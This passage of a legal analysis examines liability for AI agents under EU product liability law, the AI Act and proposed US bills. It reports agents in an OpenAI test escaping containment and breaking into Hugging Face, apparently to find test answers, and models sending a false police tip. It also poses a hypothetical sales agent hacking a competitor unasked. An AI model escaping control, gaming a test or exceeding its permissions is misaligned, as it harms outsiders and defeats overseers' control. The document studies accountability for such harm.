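| €15,000 in lost profit | No | The same |

A single fault caused the whole €21,800 loss, but the provider has to pay only €800 of it, or less than 4%. Running the bakery as sole traders would not help the couple, because the accounts would still be professional data even though they would be claiming as natural persons. The rule for physical property is more generous, since it excludes only things used exclusively for work. If the agent had ruined a laptop the couple used for both the bakery and the children's homework, they could claim for the laptop but not for the bakery's files on it.

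The new rules also benefit small claims because they no longer exclude the first €500 of property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) notes for Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the Directive by themselves. PocketOS could not have claimed under it for its customers' bookings, the delivery driver for his lost shifts, or rejected job applicants for unfair screening. The patient who bled after an AI agent renewed her blood thinner would have had a much better case in Europe, because she suffered a physical injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The new rules would not change that practice when the customer has lost only money.

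### Which countries have changed their laws

A directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, and each has to pass its own law, a step called transposition. The deadline is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's count dates from late summer:

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
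| First steps but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament later scheduled a vote on product liability reform for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that week that the law had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) told German consumers that from 9 December they could claim for lost data. Januschewsky reports that Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

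The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out may be able to claim against the state, which is much harder than suing a software company under a clear statute. Januschewsky's warning that anyone who sells an app will be liable without fault from 9 December is therefore too simple for countries without a new law, including his own.

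The national laws also differ, although the Directive generally forbids both stricter and weaker rules. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany and eight other countries keep the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland's draft omits it. Finland and Sweden also propose easier tests for the presumption that applies when proof is difficult, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the Directive. Denmark would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from its existing information, whereas Finland would limit orders to existing evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to seek out the most favourable court.

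### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive applies after harm has occurred, while the AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, imposes duties meant to prevent it. The Act applies directly, without member states having to write it into national law. Its strictest general duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

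The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The family with the photographs is neither, because private use does not make someone a deployer.

| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identifies and reduces risks | Follows the instructions and suspends use if the system appears dangerous |
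| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can supervise and stop it | Assigns competent people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging and writes technical documentation | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| After launch | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Watches for problems and informs the provider |

Blycha and colleagues point out that the provider's assessment must include reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company selling a hiring agent would have to consider the risk that busy recruiters will use the agent's ratings to reject every low-scoring applicant without reading the application.

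A customer can become the provider in three ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may leave the duties with the original provider. It can substantially modify a high-risk system, if the system is still high-risk afterwards. Or it can change the purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changes of purpose is difficult to apply to general-purpose agents. A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a company sells an agent for "office work", and a small employer asks it to rank 400 job applications. If the advertising showed the agent screening candidates, the seller intended a high-risk use and should have met the provider's duties. If the instructions ruled out hiring, the employer has changed the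 purpose and becomes the provider. If the seller promised help with any office task and never mentioned hiring, it is arguable whether the seller or the employer has the provider's duties.

An agent can also take on a high-risk use without being told to. An employer that asks it to "help fill the vacancy" may expect only a job advertisement but also get a ranked list of applicants, and ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The Act is written as if someone decides what a system is for before it runs, but an agent decides some of its tasks as it runs.

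An employer that becomes the provider would struggle to carry out the duties, because it would have to document and test a system built on a model it cannot inspect. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the instructions can therefore leave the employer with the duties but without the information needed to perform them. A careful seller would also enforce the restriction in the harness, for instance by making the agent refuse to rank applicants.

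The homeware shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, and neither is a typical coding agent. Most of the table above would not apply to the refund agent, but the shop's provider still has to make sure shoppers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, has published advice on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a model developer should assign the oversight, ownership, monitoring and independent checking of systemic risks within the company. This should help a developer decide which executive is responsible for a risk, but it does not cover whether the developer, the agent seller or the employer is responsible for a ranking.

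An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay also affects compensation claims, because the recitals to the Product Liability Directive give a missing log as an example of a broken safety rule that leads a court to presume a defect. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, a claimant who wants to use a missing log this way will need some other rule that required it.

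### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as part of an effort to simplify EU law. It would have supplemented national rules on fault, such as negligence, and businesses as well as individuals could have used it. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did.

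Without it, national law decides whether the bakery can recover its €21,000 and how it must prove its case. French law compensates purely financial loss caused by fault fairly readily, while German law usually does not. National law can still be effective against AI companies, as the Munich injunction against Google showed, but a business selling across the EU faces 27 versions of it.

The proposal would have helped less than its supporters sometimes imply. The bakery would still have had to show fault, and a valid cap in its contract could have limited its claim. The delivery driver would have had no right to the refund agent's logs, because the agent is not high-risk. He would have benefited from the presumption only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

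Its withdrawal remains controversial. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps it left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist majority split on 22 October 2026 over whether to introduce new liability rules. Socialist and Green members wanted them. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

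Business groups worry about the liability law that has survived. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce, points to the lack of liability ceilings, the new disclosure duties and the likelihood of more lawsuits. Losing the ceiling is a significant change for Germany, which had capped liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €85 million. Liability for one faulty update to a widely used medical agent could exceed that. A Bavarian business association asked Germany to transpose the directive without avoidable burdens on companies, according to Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (2025). The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, drew attention to the costs for manufacturers, especially component makers.

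The rules make one concession to small software firms, which lets a larger company that builds their software into its product agree not to pass the cost of a claim back to them. Germany's and Slovakia's draft laws left this rule out, and the German government argued that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

Consumer groups are happier with the Product Liability Directive. *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists it among the group's successes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a further law that also covers the development and testing of AI. She told Parliament that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Her comparison fits an agent that injures someone or destroys private files, which the Directive already covers. It fits the bakery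 less well, because the Directive would not make a charger's manufacturer compensate a company for lost profit either. Kokalari's reply does not help the bakery, since the AI Act punishes violations mainly through fines, which do not go to the injured business.

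## The Hugging Face intrusion and proposed American liability laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive, so most claims over faulty products depend on state law. Congress began considering who should be liable for AI agents after one of OpenAI's own tests went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose their task, so it had no agent provider or customer to share the blame with. The liability bills that followed would also cover agents that customers use, where blame is much harder to divide.

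### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on a Senate hearing, gives the number as about 1,200.

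The known harm was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. The two statements are compatible only if OpenAI meant its own customers' data or did not count access as an effect.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding more transparency from the company. The announcement says OpenAI had "released" the model, but OpenAI was still testing it internally, as Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating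 kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports. This matters legally because American product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product. Hugging Face would have had trouble using it against OpenAI, which had not yet supplied the agents to anyone.

The first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, came within days and would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. Shutting a model down might shorten an attack, but who pays for the damage is a separate question.

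### Why the hacking law may not apply

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack systems inside the test, but nobody has shown that the staff wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

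The same gap could arise with an agent that a customer has bought. Suppose a tableware wholesaler rents a sales agent and tells it to win back a hotel chain that has switched to a competitor. The sales manager expects some emails and a better offer. Without being asked, the agent enters the competitor's private computer system, copies its prices and undercuts them. The competitor spends $90,000 investigating the break-in and loses a contract worth $400,000 in profit. One company provides the agent, and another trained the model it runs on.

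If the manager had ordered the break-in, the agent would have been her tool for committing a crime. But she did not know about it, and neither did the provider or the model developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His worry is reasonable for criminal law but too broad for civil claims, because negligence does not require intent. The competitor could still argue that one of the three companies was careless.

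It would face two obstacles. Courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, and most of the $490,000 is loss of that kind. The hacking law lets victims sue offenders but expressly rules out suits under it for negligent software design, so the competitor could not use it against a developer merely for designing an agent carelessly.

If the price list was a trade secret and the manager kept using it after the wholesaler learned where the prices came from, the competitor could sue over the manager's decision. That case would be much easier to make than one over the agent's decision.

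### Four legal responses

| Measure | Who it targets | What makes them liable | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Different tests for each, described below | Senate proposal announced on 1 October; not law |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by their agents, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft released on 7 October |
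| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Nothing new, but it removes one defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI | Alleged unfair business practices and public nuisance | Filed on 16 November; undecided |

The two federal measures have little time left. If this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

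#### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the hacking law to cover both the operators and the developers of agents. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they had introduced it.

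According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call, reporting before the announcement, instead described liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. The difference matters for developers because recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, whereas a company can fail to take reasonable precautions by overlooking something.

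In the wholesaler's case, the manager would probably escape liability under either version if this was the agent's first break-in. If it had entered a supplier's system the month before and she had left it running, she would be much more likely to be held liable. The model developer could hardly deny knowing that its model could hack, since leading developers test for this, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

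The words "should have known" prevent a developer from gaining an advantage by not testing. If liability depended only on what the developer knew, it could protect itself by skipping tests, because test results are the best evidence of that knowledge.

The agent provider did not train the model, but it built the agent and may run it on its own computers, so it could be a developer, an operator or both. If the law treated only the model developer as the developer, a provider that removed the model's safeguards might face only the operator's test, which is easier to satisfy.

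Both tests would carry civil and criminal penalties, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Prison is a severe penalty for not knowing something an executive should have known, and criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. A better version might keep the reasonable-precautions test for compensation and require recklessness for a conviction.

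#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This standard is called strict liability.

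Trahan's approach would help the competitor a great deal. To prove negligence, the competitor would need the developer's records of how it trained and tested the model. Under Trahan's approach, it would mainly have to show that the agent broke in and that this caused its losses. The $90,000 should be fairly easy to prove. For the $400,000, the competitor would also have to show that the hotel chain would have stayed if the agent had not seen its prices.

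Published descriptions of the draft concentrate on developers. The wholesaler might therefore face only ordinary negligence claims, although it decided what the agent could do and stood to gain from the contract. If it knew the developer would pay for any break-in, it would have less reason to supervise the agent closely. The developer could charge careless customers more or refuse to serve them, but only if it could tell which ones were careless.

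The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed a model bill that covers developers, distributors and deployers. The developer counts as the manufacturer of its AI model unless someone else alters it substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could hold all three parties jointly and severally liable, so the competitor could collect the full $490,000 from any one of them. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

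The model bill would also void contracts between businesses that shift liability from frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, to others. That could affect indemnities like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms. Without such a rule, a developer could pay the competitor under strict liability and then recover the money from a small agent provider that had signed the developer's standard contract.

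#### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The wholesaler therefore could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But it could make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody would expect a sales agent to break into a competitor's computers. The competitor would answer that such break-ins had been in the news since July. That answer is stronger against the developer, which may have seen similar behaviour in its own tests, than against a wholesaler that sells plates.

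AB 316 is useful mostly because it stops defendants from wasting time with a bad argument. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected a similar argument without such a law. The competitor would still need a valid claim, such as negligence, and AB 316 does not create one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

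Much of the case concerns what OpenAI disclosed. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and other material of little use.

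OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may be true, but it is a weak defence because a whole industry can be careless, as the court recognised in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. The second is more relevant to what the court should order now than to whether OpenAI was careful in July.

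Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which lets courts order whoever interferes with rights that a community shares to stop. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, so Bonta avoids the main difficulty with the federal hacking law.

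The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If both defendants paid the maximum for every violation, the penalties would come to $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents, $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the July attack, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had read misleading safety claims. Depending on the count, court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing could matter much more or much less than the penalties.

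A suit like this would do little for the competitor in the wholesaler's case. One break-in at one company is unlikely to be a public nuisance. An attorney general could pursue the agent provider for advertising that its agents never exceeded their permissions, but the penalties would go to the government. Restitution returns money that a defendant obtained improperly, but the competitor paid its $90,000 to its own investigators. The competitor might still benefit if the state's case brought out evidence about how the model behaved in tests.

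Blycha and colleagues see the suit as a test of whether AI providers' safeguards are adequate. That is true of the safeguards providers use in their own testing. But the suit will not decide how to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer, because no customer was involved in the July intrusion.

### The White House and the FTC

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push opens blame game for models gone rogue* that President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models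 get out of hand.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. In September, he took a different position, saying that responsibility lies with those who instruct agents.

In the wholesaler's case, the defendant under Bessent's principle would be the developer or the agent provider. Under Ferguson's, it would be the wholesaler, which gave the only instruction, although that instruction was to win back a hotel chain. Ferguson's principle works well when a customer tells an agent to do something harmful, but less well when the agent chooses the harmful method. Customers' instructions often leave a lot open. For example, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a request to "book a good hotel in New York" could produce a far more expensive booking than the customer expected.

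Bessent's principle also goes further than existing law. The creator of an AI system is generally liable if it was careless or sold a defective product, and courts have not settled whether an agent is a product. Making creators liable for everything their systems generate would require a new law, probably one closer to Trahan's draft than to the administration's stated policy.

On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. A moral commitment may encourage companies to prevent break-ins, but it would not give the competitor anything to enforce in court.

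Relying on existing law has some merit. Ohm told senators that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and that the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could also be used. In an earlier statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI said existing law would work well in some respects, but warned that courts can rule only on the cases before them, may respond slowly, and could leave victims uncompensated. Under this flexible system, an injured company could have to pay for years of litigation to find out whether it has a claim.

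### Negligence or strict liability

Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the main difficulty with negligence, which is that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk that an agent harms outsiders. If so, some people will be harmed even though every company took reasonable care, and under negligence they will have to bear the losses themselves.

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much companies invest in safety. Suppose a developer's sales agents would cause outsiders $10 million of harm a year without safeguards, and well-known safeguards costing $2 million would reduce that to $4 million. A court would expect a reasonable company to spend $2 million to prevent $6 million of harm, so the developer will probably install the safeguards under either rule. It would then owe the remaining $4 million under strict liability but nothing under negligence.

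Now suppose the developer's engineers think another $1 million a year of research would prevent $3 million of the remaining harm. No outsider knows about this idea, so no claimant can accuse the company of negligence for ignoring it. If the agents earn $3 million a year after the cost of the ordinary safeguards, a negligence rule would let the developer skip the research and keep all $3 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million a year without the research, but make $1 million a year if the research worked. It would have a good reason to do the research, and to stop selling the agents if the research failed.

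Weil has made this kind of argument for several years. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that negligence cases tend to examine specific precautions, such as a missing safeguard, rather than whether a company should have built or released a system at all. American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and he proposed treating the development of advanced AI as one of them.

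He also argued that even strict liability has a limit, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. He proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could easily have been much worse. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, compensation for access to five datasets might be modest, but the agents had defeated the controls meant to contain them, and another target could have been a hospital. It is hard to estimate how much worse the harm could have been, so a jury could arrive at almost any figure.

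#### Dividing responsibility by what the agent did

*Acting with AI*, the June 2026 paper that proposed confirmation before high-risk actions, offers a more selective rule. Courts would use the agent's log to classify the step that caused the harm. They would consider whether a person had set a goal, whether the step served that goal, whether it was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation.

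The paper compares the agent to an independent contractor when the step served the customer's goal but the agent chose the method. A business that hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. The paper would therefore hold the developer or deployer responsible for giving the agent dangerous abilities without adequate limits, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the method.

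The paper compares an agent that pursued a different goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the employer's work for private purposes. The employee is liable for harm caused on a frolic, and the employer usually is not. Because an AI agent cannot pay damages, the paper proposes holding the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The paper's example of a badly chosen method comes from a New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that amount, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under the paper's approach, asking for meetings would not by itself authorise a five-figure commitment.

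The wholesaler's agent also chose a bad method. It was still pursuing its assigned goal, because copying the prices helped it win back the hotel chain. The competitor would have to show that the developer or provider had failed to set proper limits. The wholesaler would probably not be liable unless it had approved the break-in or ignored a warning.

The paper's strict liability rule for frolics might not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, the incident that made rogue agents famous. If the agents were looking for the test answers, they too were pursuing their assigned goal by a forbidden method. This seems the wrong place to draw the line, because a company whose computers have been broken into suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was still working on its task.

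The contractor comparison also gives users a reason to write vague instructions. A manager who told the agent exactly how to approach the hotel chain might be liable for controlling its method, while one who wrote "win them back, whatever it takes" could claim that the agent had chosen everything. The paper partly deals with this by increasing the user's share of the blame if the user knowingly gave the agent broad authority. A court would still have to decide whether "whatever it takes" granted that authority or was just a figure of speech.

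#### Objections to strict liability

Developers object that they cannot control what customers do with their models. When California considered SB 1047, a safety bill for large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, Meta and other opponents argued that it would make developers responsible for how other people used their models. This objection is strong when a customer orders an attack, but much weaker when an agent breaks into a company unasked, because the developer is better placed to prevent that than a customer such as a tableware wholesaler. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

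Another objection is that liability could slow American companies while Chinese ones continue. At the September hearing, Republican senators including Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China. They were talking about regulation in general, and the effect of strict liability would depend on its details. If American courts applied it to every agent that harmed someone in the United States, foreign developers would be liable too, though collecting damages from them could be difficult. A country also gains little from faster development if its own companies bear the cost of the break-ins.

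A better economic objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its agents do to outsiders, but the developer cannot charge outsiders for the benefits. If an agent helps thousands of people who never pay for it, full liability could drive a worthwhile product off the market. A negligence rule partly avoids this problem because careful companies are not liable, but it leaves victims to bear the losses while other people receive the benefits.

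Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an agent could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure the risk. Neither the wholesaler nor its insurer could easily estimate the chance that the sales agent would hack someone. A large developer could spread the cost over many customers, which is a reason to put strict liability on developers before applying it to small businesses. But if one fault in a model caused break-ins at thousands of companies, even a large developer might be unable to pay.

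The hardest case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer cannot monitor the customers or withdraw the model after the first break-in, and users can remove its safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency, 葉 reports. Strict liability would still allow these models, but a small developer might stop publishing them if it had to pay for every break-in by a stranger's modified copy. The Future of Life Institute's exception for substantial and unforeseeable alterations may not help much, because developers know that people remove safeguards. A law could instead hold whoever removed the safeguards responsible, but the competitor would first have to find that person.
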